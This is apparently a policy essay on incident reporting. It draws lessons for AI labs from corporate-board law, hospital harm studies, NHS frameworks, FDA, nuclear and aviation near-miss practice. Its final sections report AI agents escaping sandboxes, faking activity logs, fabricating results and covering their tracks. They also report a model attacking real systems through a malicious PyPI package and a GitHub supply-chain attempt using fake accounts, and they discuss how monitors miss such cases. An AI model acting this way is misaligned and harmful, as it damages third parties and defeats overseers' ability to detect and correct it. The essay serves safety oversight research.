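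Little is public about what the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic heard in 2026. OpenAI's safety bodies reviewed its response to the Hugging Face attack, but the public doesn't know whether any director had heard of the message board beforehand. The public also doesn't know whether the directors were told that two employees had reportedly warned executives about monitoring. If they weren't, the situation would resemble the Boeing case, in which managers allegedly knew of warnings that the directors never saw. Anthropic has published risk reports and accounts of its own incidents, but these don't reveal what its directors and trustees asked.

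Stockholders may be able to find out more, because Delaware law lets them demand a company's books and records. Boeing's stockholders obtained more than 44,100 documents this way before they sued. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Arámburo and Khanna, 2026) describes OpenAI as heading for a public sale of shares, which would give many more people the right to demand records.

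### Does the law make boards ask about violations?

Directors have more to fear from ignoring evidence of lawbreaking than from misjudging a lawful risk. A cautious board might therefore ask its managers for a list of violations, and the managers might pass that request down to the people who rate anomalies. The filtering claim would then apply to boards too.

The General Motors case supports part of this argument. Stockholders sued GM's directors over a deadly defect in the ignition switch, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their suit in 2016. GM's engineers had labeled the defect a matter of "customer convenience." The company's system for reporting defects failed to alert the directors to it for five years, according to the legal blog Delaware Litigation. The directors still weren't liable, because GM had a reporting system and the stockholders' complaint was that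 it should have had a better one.

That shows that the law allows a poor filter, not that it creates one. The Boeing record also fits the argument poorly, because the directors seem to have asked about production far more than about violations.

*Marchand* and *Boeing* give directors a reason to ask about safety itself, because under those rulings a regulator's approval does not prove that a board did its job. Zurn also criticized Boeing's directors for relying on whatever managers chose to send them, which was mostly favorable. A board that took this seriously would require regular safety reports that included bad news, and would give employees a way to contact the board. It would then be more likely to hear about an unexplained AI behavior, even one that broke no rule.

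The rulings also give directors a reason to want written records, even though such records create legal risk for the company. Zurn inferred that any helpful evidence missing from Boeing's documents did not exist. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) therefore reminds directors to document their oversight in a form they can show to stockholders. A board could respond by asking harder questions, or only by keeping fuller minutes.

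This pressure, like other liability, tends to come late. *Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) places the case in a series of rulings that each followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety.

Even a disaster may not hold directors' attention for long. Boeing's board created a committee on airplane policies in April 2019, after the second crash and two months before *Marchand*. The committee held 18 fact-finding sessions with experts, and more than half had only one director present.

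## Harm as a threshold, tested in hospitals

Nobody knows what share of their warnings NASA and Boeing missed, because investigators looked mainly at the ones that preceded a disaster. Hospitals can estimate what share of injuries go unreported, because a patient's chart describes what happened whether or not anyone filed an incident report. Reviewers can find the injuries in a sample of charts and then check which ones staff reported.

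Hospital reporting also tests how well harm works as the threshold for a duty to report or act. Most of California's definition of a critical safety incident sets that threshold at death or injury. If harm is easy to recognize and staff reliably report it, such a threshold at least captures the incidents it is meant to cover.

### Checking charts against reports

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services has made this comparison twice. The earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), started with a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65.

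Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of possible harm, such as a new diagnosis during the stay or a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then reviewed 420 cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. Of these, 128 caused serious harm, such as a longer stay or death. The other 174 required treatment but caused no lasting harm.

The investigators described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether any incident reporting system had recorded it. Hospitals answered about 293 events and had recorded 40 of them, or 14%. All 189 hospitals that replied had a system designed to record harm to patients.

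Medical care can harm patients without anyone making a mistake, as when a patient reacts badly to the right drug, so the other 86% were not all errors that staff had covered up or overlooked. The true capture rate may have been somewhat higher, because hospitals were answering two years later and some may have withheld records for fear of liability. The chart reviewers counted only injuries, so the study can't show how many near misses went unreported.

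### Why staff did not report

The investigators asked hospital administrators, not the nurses and doctors involved, why staff had not reported each event, so the answers are informed guesses. Administrators thought staff had not seen 62% of all the events as something to report.

| Administrators' explanation | Share of all harm events |
| --- | --- |
| No visible error caused the harm | 12% |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
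| The harm was slight, or staff had dealt with it | 11% |
| The event was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| Such events happen often in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No explanation | 2% |

The row about mandatory lists, which comes closest to compliance framing, accounts for about a tenth of the unreported events. Staff apparently passed over more events, a fifth of all of them, because they expected that kind of harm or saw it often, much as NASA's managers got used to foam hitting the shuttle. They reported only one of 17 events involving catheters, a common source of infection.

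By contrast, staff reported every fall in the sample. Hospitals had trained them to report falls, and a fall happens at a particular moment that everyone can see. This supports the view that a category can make people look harder. But some administrators worried that the category also drew money toward preventing falls and away from problems that develop slowly, such as blood clots.

Changing the threshold would not have solved the main problem. Hospitals had recorded two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported deaths included four from excessive bleeding after patients received blood thinners. Any threshold based on harm would include a death, but staff still have to recognize that the treatment contributed to it, which is hard when the patient was already very ill.

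For the remaining quarter of events, administrators said staff usually reported that type of harm but had not done so in these cases. They suspected that staff were short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report.

Doctors may also have reasons for not reporting that administrators don't hear. For *Beyond Blame*, Waring (2005) interviewed 28 specialist physicians in the UK. Fear of blame discouraged them from reporting, but so did a common belief that errors were "inevitable" and reporting therefore "pointless." They also disliked paperwork and worried that managers would use the reports to control their work. Such doctors might not report more even if a hospital promised never to punish them. In the American figures, nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports, which is consistent with Waring's account. But we can't tell from so few interviews how many doctors share these views.

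### The 2025 study

The inspector general repeated the comparison using 299 harm events from October 2018, which the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) had identified among 770 Medicare patients. Hospitals gave responses for 266 of the events and had recorded 94 of those, or about 35%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had missed 49%, and the investigators could not tell what had happened to the other 16%.

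The rise from 14% to 35% probably overstates the improvement, because the later study counted events caught by other surveillance systems as well as by incident reports. Hospitals found many of the 94 events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. They may have become better at detecting harm without staff becoming more willing to report it.

Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* adds that hospitals found 20% of the missed events difficult to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. Recording was not standard practice for about one in six missed events. Several hospitals required staff to record only events that led to serious injury or death, a rule much like California's. Yet hospitals in the study were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm,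 so a high threshold can't be the main reason they missed so many events.

Recording an event did not mean that anyone investigated it:

| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| Events the hospital had recorded | 40 | 94 |
| Recorded events with information about follow-up | 40 | 48 |
| Events the hospital investigated | 28 | 17 |
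| Events that led to a change | 5 | 11 |

The numbers are too small to show that hospitals now investigate less, but their reasons for not investigating are more informative. In the 2012 study, hospitals skipped 12 events because they suspected the events were isolated and unlikely to recur. In the later study, according to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals said that an event was not preventable, that they had immediately found and fixed the cause, or that it was a known complication and therefore understood. Some of these judgments were surely right, but a hospital that has not investigated an event may have little evidence that it was isolated or unpreventable.

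### When a hospital must tell an outsider

Hospitals must also report some events to state governments or to a federal system that tracks infections. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) compares these requirements with what hospitals reported. (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare.) Of the 94 recorded events, 15 met a state or federal reporting requirement, and hospitals had reported five of those. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 to outside groups.

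Most of the harm that hospitals in the study recorded therefore fell outside any external reporting duty. That counts against a strict version of the filtering claim, that people notice only what they must report. But it doesn't show which of those events the hospitals investigated.

The ten missing reports show that a clear duty can also fail because someone misapplies a definition. One hospital did not report an intestinal infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, which would have exempted it. Physicians who reviewed the chart found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. In another unreported case, a patient died after waiting five days for surgery to treat dying intestinal tissue. When the investigators asked, staff could not confirm whether anyone had reported the case.

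Regulators paid little attention to what the reporting systems missed. Medicare requires hospitals to track harm and analyze its causes, and most hospitals show they comply by passing an accreditor's inspection. In the earlier study, accreditors told the HHS Office of Inspector General that their inspectors look mainly at how a hospital uses its information, and would not examine how it collects reports unless they saw signs of a problem. A hospital could therefore pass while recording only one in seven injuries, as long as it handled the recorded ones well.

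In 2025 the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CMS make sure inspectors prioritize this requirement. Its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* lists the recommendation as closed in November 2025, although CMS had not carried it out.

### Protected records

In 2005, Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which gives some of this work in hospitals legal protection. A hospital can send reports and analyses to a patient safety organization, which studies reports from many hospitals and recommends improvements. The law generally keeps this material confidential and out of court, though it does not protect the patient's ordinary medical record. Unlike attorney-client privilege, the protection does not require lawyers to run the inquiry. Schwarcz and colleagues have proposed a similar protection for investigations of cyberattacks.

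The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concludes that the program has fallen short in helping hospitals nationwide learn from one another. Removing one legal risk may help, but it doesn't give staff more time or make them better at recognizing harm.

Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can measure. The inspector general's count of seven voluntary reports leaves out anything hospitals sent to patient safety organizations, because the law protects that information. Hospitals may have shared more than the count suggests.

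### England's experience with a severity threshold

From 2010 to 2023, England's National Health Service (NHS) had a policy called the Serious Incident Framework. It required an investigation mainly when an incident caused serious harm, such as an avoidable death or injury. Hospitals had 72 hours to decide whether an incident qualified and 60 working days to finish most investigations.

The written definition also covered events with great "potential for learning," which could have included an odd event that hurt nobody. In practice, staff mostly went by the outcome. For *Closing investigations*, Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues (2025) interviewed 49 people who had managed serious incidents at six NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services.

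One interviewee's trust had reported 44 serious pressure ulcers in a year. Each needed its own report, and the reports often listed the same five or six contributing factors. The interviewee asked why staff should leave patients to write a report that would "tell us something that we already know." Another interviewee said staff sometimes missed subtler signs, such as a sudden rise to 30 falls in a month on one ward. Any one of those falls might have been too minor to investigate, but the increase needed an explanation.

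Deadlines made this worse. Commissioners, who pay for NHS care, and the health regulator both checked whether investigations finished on time. A member of one patient safety team described the attitude to follow-up actions as "it needs to be green as opposed to anything else," meaning that managers cared most about marking work as complete.

The duty in England's old policy made trusts investigate, and they produced far more reports than they probably would have chosen to write. But it used up investigators' time on familiar problems. A reporting duty can therefore lead to more investigations but leave staff with less attention for unexplained events.

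The interviews took place while trusts were switching to a new policy, and NHS leaders had already decided to abandon the old one. This may have encouraged interviewees to remember its faults. The researchers also didn't count the warnings that trusts missed, so they can explain how a severity threshold could crowd out other work, but not how much it did.

### Investigating where there is something to learn

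The replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, abolished the "serious incident" category and its threshold. Each trust now studies its own incidents, complaints and other data, and publishes a plan for responding to different types of problem. It reviews the plan every 12 to 18 months.

Under NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2025), trusts should study an incident when they do not understand what contributed to it and little work to fix the problem is under way. If earlier investigations have explained that type of incident and the trust is already working on the causes, it should focus on those improvements. A trust with 44 similar cases of pressure ulcers could therefore record them all, speak to the patients, and use the time saved on reports to prevent further cases. Trusts should also consider responding to events that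 their response plans do not cover but that reveal an unexpected level of risk.

Some fixed rules remain. A trust must investigate any death that was more likely than not due to problems in care. It must also respond to every "Never Event," the NHS's term for certain serious errors that hospitals should always be able to prevent, such as operating on the wrong part of the body. The response no longer has to be a full investigation.

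Under the new policy, trusts come much closer to asking why something happened before asking which category it fits. Its weakness is that people can wrongly believe they understand a problem. American hospitals didn't investigate known complications because they said they already understood them, and NASA's managers thought they understood the O-ring damage. As a safeguard, under NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, a trust that skips an individual response should be monitoring whether its existing improvements work. If pressure ulcers keep appearing at the same rate, the trust has a reason to doubt its explanation.

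### Has the change worked?

*Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, a review by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), reports that staff generally like the new approach. They welcome the move away from blaming individuals and the freedom to choose an investigation method. But many lack the skills and support to use the approach. By July 2025, 21,952 NHS staff had enrolled in HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 had completed it. Some trusts had set up teams of dedicated investigators, while staff at others attended training in their own time.

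The review also reports that trusts now often hold an "after action review" where they would once have investigated. This is a structured discussion in which staff compare what they expected with what happened and ask what they can learn from the difference. It is a sensible way to examine an anomaly and takes far fewer resources than an investigation, but it can be superficial if the person leading it has little training. The review that reports this is limited evidence, because the only people interviewed for it were the body's own investigators and teachers.

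Coroners have found deaths that trusts should have examined more closely. In *Mohammad Asghar*, Irvine (2025), the senior coroner for East London, criticized a London trust for not carrying out a patient safety investigation into the death of an 82-year-old man in September 2024. Staff had injured his bladder while inserting a catheter, and the court found that the injury contributed to his death. A medical examiner had raised concerns, and the court had directed the trust to review the case. Irvine concluded that senior staff still did not understand what should trigger a patient safety investigation.

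The trust may have reasoned that the catheter was necessary and that the trust's care had not been at fault, but the coroner's report does not give the trust's explanation. The case still shows a drawback of flexible rules. A rule that depends on what a trust thinks it could learn gives the trust more room to decide that it would learn nothing, whereas an outsider can check whether an event met a strict rule's definition.

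HSJ, a publication that covers the NHS, found seven cases involving nine people in which coroners criticized an investigation under the new policy or the lack of one. *The impact of the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* (Viggers, Evans and Newbold, 2026) discusses nine coroners' reports that mention the policy. These failures are serious, but without a count of similar failures before 2023, they can't show that the new policy is worse than the old one. And because coroners investigate deaths, they would rarely see a trust learn something useful from a minor event it would previously have ignored.

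Nobody has yet shown that the change makes patients safer. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor and Berzins (2026) compared the recommendations from investigations under the two approaches in mental health care, and noted that it is unknown whether the new approach will improve learning or care. The government's health research institute is funding a larger evaluation, which began in 2022.

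### The FDA's test for a faulty device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI programs that analyze scans or guide surgeons. Its rules require manufacturers to report when they have information that reasonably suggests a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days.

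The malfunction test makes this rule much better than most of SB 53 at catching near misses, because a malfunction can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. But hospitals, which see the devices in use, are only required to report deaths and serious injuries, and can choose whether to report malfunctions.

Suppose an AI program checks brain scans for bleeding, and its maker advertises that it detects 90% of bleeds. It misses one, but a radiologist sees the bleed and the patient gets the right treatment. The hospital has no duty to report the miss, so the maker may never hear about it. If it does, it has to decide whether the miss was a malfunction, which the FDA defines as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise work as intended. One miss is consistent with the advertised rate, which implies ten misses in every hundred bleeds.

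Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the program starts missing 20 of every 100 bleeds. That would be a failure, but each miss would look like the ones the maker had warned about. To detect the change, someone would have to collect harmless misses and compare them with the total number of bleeds.

### What reports about AI devices can prove

In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analyzed 266 reports to the FDA from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Only 16% described harm, while 66% described hazards that could have caused it. So the FDA hears about many problems before anyone is hurt.

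However, 82% of the events involved problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Staff can often see that an image is bad, but a wrong answer based on a good image is harder to spot because someone has to know the right answer. Few reports describe such errors, which could mean that they are rare or that people seldom recognize them.

Problems with how people used the devices made up 7% of the events but were about four times as likely to involve harm. An investigation that examined only the software could miss these problems.

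A February 2026 Reuters investigation of TruDi shows how hard it is to establish cause from these reports. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its manufacturer, Acclarent, added AI in 2021. Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events afterward. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

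The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that AI made the system more dangerous. The FDA does not confirm each report, and a report can be incomplete or duplicate another. More surgeons may have used the system after 2021, and nobody can calculate a rate without the number of operations. A surgeon can also injure a patient while a navigation system is working correctly. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, told Reuters that no credible evidence linked the AI to the injuries. To settle the question, investigators would need the system's logs from each operation and a way to establish the instrument's actual position.

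### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

An older case shows what researchers can find without waiting for incident reports. Epic, an electronic health records company, offered hospitals a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center.

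Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of those cases, even though it generated alerts for 18% of all stays. Epic objected that hospitals need to adjust the model to their own patients before using it, and overhauled the model in 2022.

The researchers used essentially the same method as the inspector general, comparing alerts with each patient's chart. Incident reports would have been a poor way to find the problem, because a doctor who recognized sepsis without an alert would have treated the patient and had little reason to report the software. If the patient died, staff would probably have attributed the death to the sepsis.

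Any duty to report device failures probably did not apply. The FDA's rule covers medical devices, and Epic supplied the model without FDA clearance when it was unsettled whether such software counted as a device. The agency issued guidance in 2022 that treated sepsis warnings as a device function. Even if the rule had applied, a hospital would have had to report a missed alert only if it suspected that the miss contributed to a death or serious injury.

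### How far this applies to AI labs

An AI lab could measure its own reporting in the same way. Researchers would read a random sample of complete transcripts, list the anomalies, and check how many the lab's monitors or staff had already recorded. Labs have an advantage over hospitals because their logs can include every command a model ran and much of its written reasoning, while a hospital chart contains only what somebody measured or chose to write down.

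But AI labs often lack a reliable way to decide what counts as a missed warning. Physicians can usually agree on whether a patient developed an infection, and they know from long experience which infections are dangerous. Two researchers could read the same note in a shared folder and disagree about whether it was a warning or a harmless quirk, and the transcript might not show who was right. A model can also tamper with the evidence, as agents did during the Hugging Face attack when they faked parts of their own activity logs.

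AI labs and hospitals may also miss events for different reasons. Software finds most anomalies at the large labs, so tired employees who dislike paperwork hinder detection less than they do in hospitals. Familiarity could still affect how people respond to an alert. Staff at OpenAI had reportedly seen models escape from sandboxes before, just as nurses had seen many infections from catheters.

Rare events would also make the comparison much harder. About a quarter of Medicare patients suffered some harm, so a sample of fewer than 800 was enough to find around 300 events. If a serious anomaly occurred in one of every 100,000 coding sessions, a lab would have to review about 30 million sessions to find as many. OpenAI's monitor checks sessions on that scale, but people could not read them all. A lab that relied on the same monitor to find the anomalies would have no independent way to learn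 what the monitor had missed.

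## Near misses, and how to choose what to investigate before harm

Hospitals can learn what they missed by counting past injuries. An AI lab would rather find a dangerous anomaly before it hurts anyone, so it needs a way to choose cases that does not depend on harm having already happened. Nuclear regulators and aviation authorities have used such methods for decades.

### Hazards, near misses and precursors

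A hazard is a condition that could cause harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. A precursor is an event on a possible path to a serious accident.

Suppose hundreds of sandboxes share a login that lets models write to a storage server. The login is a hazard even when no model misuses it. If a model deletes the server's files and an engineer restores them before anyone needs them, that is a near miss. If a model uses the server to reach the internet and only checks the weather, nothing came close to harm, but the event is a precursor because a model attacking another company would have to take the same step.

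The main argument for studying near misses is that they often have the same causes as accidents, and which one occurs is a matter of luck. Near misses are also far more common, so an organization can learn from them sooner. In 1931, the American insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many companies concluded that they could prevent disasters by reducing small accidents.

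That works only if small and large accidents share causes. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, executives were visiting partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day of work. The rig's record on slips and falls provided little information about the state of the well. An AI lab could likewise stop its models from cheating on coding tests without learning whether they would break into another company's servers.

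People also tend to draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in experiments that people judged a manager whose project had succeeded by luck about as favorably as one whose project had gone smoothly. People who knew about a near miss also tended to take more risk. An organization therefore needs a way to score events that doesn't depend on how they turned out.

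### How nuclear regulators score an event

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation shut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was not damaged. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake at higher power could be much worse. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators had not received the warning. They cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted.

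The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, started its Accident Sequence Precursor program that year. Plants must report certain failures to the NRC. Its analysts then use a computer model of the plant, which contains the combinations of failures that could damage the core and the probability of each failure. They mark the equipment that failed as broken, leave everything else at its usual reliability, and calculate the probability that such an event would end in core damage. The NRC counts the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

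Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The core would overheat only if the backup generators failed (a one in 1,000 chance) and staff then failed to restore power in time (a one in 20 chance). The chance of core damage is therefore one in 20,000, or 50 times the threshold. The event counts as a precursor even if the generators started at once and nobody was ever in danger.

For the program's first study, published in 1982, researchers screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They examined about 530 closely and counted 169 precursors, less than 1% of all the reports screened.

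The program has shown that regulators can rank thousands of harmless events by how close each came to disaster. Whether it prevents disasters is harder to show, because meltdowns were already rare before it began, though no American power reactor has had one since Three Mile Island. The program can also rank only the problems that someone has found. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Staff had seen deposits from the leak for years without working out what they meant, and the NRC rated the event a significant precursor only after workers found the hole.

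### How aviation gets people to report

Airlines and regulators learn about many near misses from the people who made the mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines.

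The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and others report such mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it and removes names, so the regulator doesn't learn who reported what. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

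Under Annex 13, an international aviation agreement, countries also formally investigate serious incidents, which are events that nearly became accidents, such as two aircraft narrowly avoiding a collision. Investigators try to prevent the next accident and leave punishment to others. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites this no-blame principle as a model for AI.

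Voluntary reports are useful for finding hazards, such as a confusing chart or runway sign, and for learning why someone made a mistake. They can't be used to measure how often these problems occur, because nobody knows how many go unreported. A joint team from government and the airline industry calculated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. The team used incident data to choose its safety measures, but planes were also getting better warning systems, so the reports can account for only part of the drop.

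### Ten thousand anomalies and fifty investigations

Suppose an AI lab records 10,000 anomalies a month, of which 20 are precursors. It screens them with software that flags 90% of the precursors and 5% of the rest. That produces 18 true flags (0.9 × 20) and 499 false ones (0.05 × 9,980). Precursors are so rare that only about 3.5% of the 517 flags are correct, even though the software is fairly accurate.

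The lab has enough people for 50 root-cause investigations a month. If it chooses 50 of the flags at random, it will investigate 1.7 precursors on average (50 × 18 ÷ 517) and have about an 84% chance of investigating at least one. Without the screen, 50 random investigations would include 0.1 precursors on average.

The screen misses two of the 20 precursors, and about 16 more stay in the queue because nobody has time to investigate them. Software that flagged all 20 would therefore barely help, raising the average number investigated to 1.9. Halving the number of false flags would raise it to 3.4.

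Grouping the flags by cause can help even more. Suppose the 18 flagged precursors have three causes, with six events each, and the 499 false flags have 47 other causes. A random sample of 50 flags would cover all three dangerous causes only about 9% of the time, because many of the sampled flags would share a cause. Investigating one flag from each of the 50 groups would cover all three.

This depends on sorting the flags correctly before anyone has explained them. If staff put six precursors in a group with 30 harmless events because they all involved the same folder, an investigator who picked one event at random would choose a harmless one five times out of six, and the lab might then close the whole group.

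If each precursor has a 1% chance of hurting someone, a rule that required actual harm would lead to an investigation only about once every five months, after about 100 precursors.

| How the lab chooses | Precursors investigated per month, on average | Chance of at least one in a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 at random from all anomalies | 0.1 | 10% |
| 50 at random from the flags | 1.7 | 84% |
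| One flag from each of 50 groups | 3 | 100% if the groups are correct |
| Only precursors that hurt someone | 0.2 | 18% |

The harm rule does better than investigating a random sample of all anomalies, and it wastes no effort on false flags, but somebody has to get hurt before each investigation.

### Too many reports

The most obvious objection to investigating before harm is overload. Reading all 517 flags, at ten minutes each, would take staff about 86 hours, which is manageable. But if each root-cause investigation took one person a week, 50 of them would need about 12 people working full time. If a lab adopted a broad definition of a precursor without hiring anyone, the main result would be a longer backlog of investigations.

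People may also report defensively, passing on everything so that nobody can accuse them of missing something. If the lab punished staff for every missed precursor, they might loosen the software until it flagged 20% of the harmless anomalies instead of 5%. The 50 investigations would then cover only 0.4 precursors on average, with about a 37% chance of covering at least one. The economist Előd Takáts has described a similar effect in banking, where heavy fines for missing a suspicious transaction can lead banks to report so many that the government learns less. The FAA's waiver avoids some of this by rewarding people who report their own mistakes, although a pilot may file a report mainly to get the protection.

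Carl Macrae helped conduct the interviews about serious incidents in English hospitals. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), he argues that health services copied aviation's practice of collecting reports but paid too little attention to investigating them and acting on the results. A hospital can then treat a rising number of reports as success, even if nobody has learned anything from them.

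Even in aviation, recorded near misses can go unaddressed. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined existing records from October 2021 through December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and a commercial plane came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA already had enough reports to discover the danger, but someone needed to group them by location and move the helicopter route.

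### A threshold for AI without a model of the plant

The NRC's method depends on a model of how a reactor can fail. No AI lab has a comparable model, because nobody can list the combinations of events through which an AI system might cause a disaster, let alone give each a probability.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a substitute based partly on the rules for nuclear power and aviation. Before releasing a powerful model, a company would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens one of the claims would count as an incident, which the company would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate the cause and require every relevant company to make changes.

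If a company had claimed that its agents could not communicate between sandboxes, a note in a shared folder would count as an incident because it contradicted the claim, even if it fit no legal category of harm. But companies would write the claims, and few events can contradict a vague one. Ortega's proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would not have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though Ortega acknowledges that companies could in principle write such claims before release.

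Gomez and colleagues tested eight criteria on ten real incidents. One criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness other systems might share. A security hole in a platform for AI agents met this criterion, though the hole had done little damage so far. But the criteria as a whole excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers had classed as a near miss. Including a criterion for near misses therefore does not guarantee that every near miss will be selected.

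Another of their criteria is to group events with the same root cause, an idea they took from the EU's rules on digital failures at financial companies. For harms that occur continuously, they suggest escalating when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. An AI lab would have to choose carefully what to measure, since an alarm that tracked all unauthorized messages between agents would have missed the rise in serious ones at OpenAI.

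### The incidents companies have found

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Agents had escaped from sandboxes, gained unauthorized permissions, made up results and tried to cover their tracks.

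These 44 cases show that the problem occurred at more than one company. They don't show how common it was, because nobody has published how many agent sessions they came from. As in aviation, a company may have contributed more cases because it looked harder.

Anthropic later searched its records for incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents, which it disclosed on July 30. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August while preparing material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Simple checks for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Meta's models have also gained unauthorized access to outside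 systems.

Anthropic's search is much like the invented screen, but it had more than two million flags for every incident, too many for people to read. Relying on Claude instead is risky, because one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed an incident in which the model's own reasoning persuaded it that no real harm was occurring. The wider search found that incident again, but it looked for break-ins as serious as the ones Anthropic already knew about, so we can learn little from it about how many milder precursors were in the same records.

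Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. The models had been taking hacking tests that mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models had regularly written that the systems they attacked were simulated. Researchers then reran parts of the tests with stronger evidence that the targets were real. One model, Mythos 5, usually kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task.

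Cutting off internet access addresses an operational failure, but biased reasoning requires work on the model. Anthropic had published the weaker explanation partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A short reporting deadline could lead companies to make the same mistake, unless they also have to re-examine a case after reporting it.

### A British test that hurt nobody

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It gave seven models a hacking challenge with internet access and some of the developers' safeguards turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions toward real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), they occurred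 in nine of the model's 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, corrupting software that other people will install. It submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that several attempts had narrowly failed.

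One of Anthropic's incidents shows how a similar attempt could have ended. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The same model used much the same method in the British case, but a person stopped it. The two cases support the idea that near misses and accidents can share causes.

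A rule that required harm before an investigation would have excluded the British incident. AISI (2026) considered it worth studying because people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks and need to understand why the models do unexpected things.

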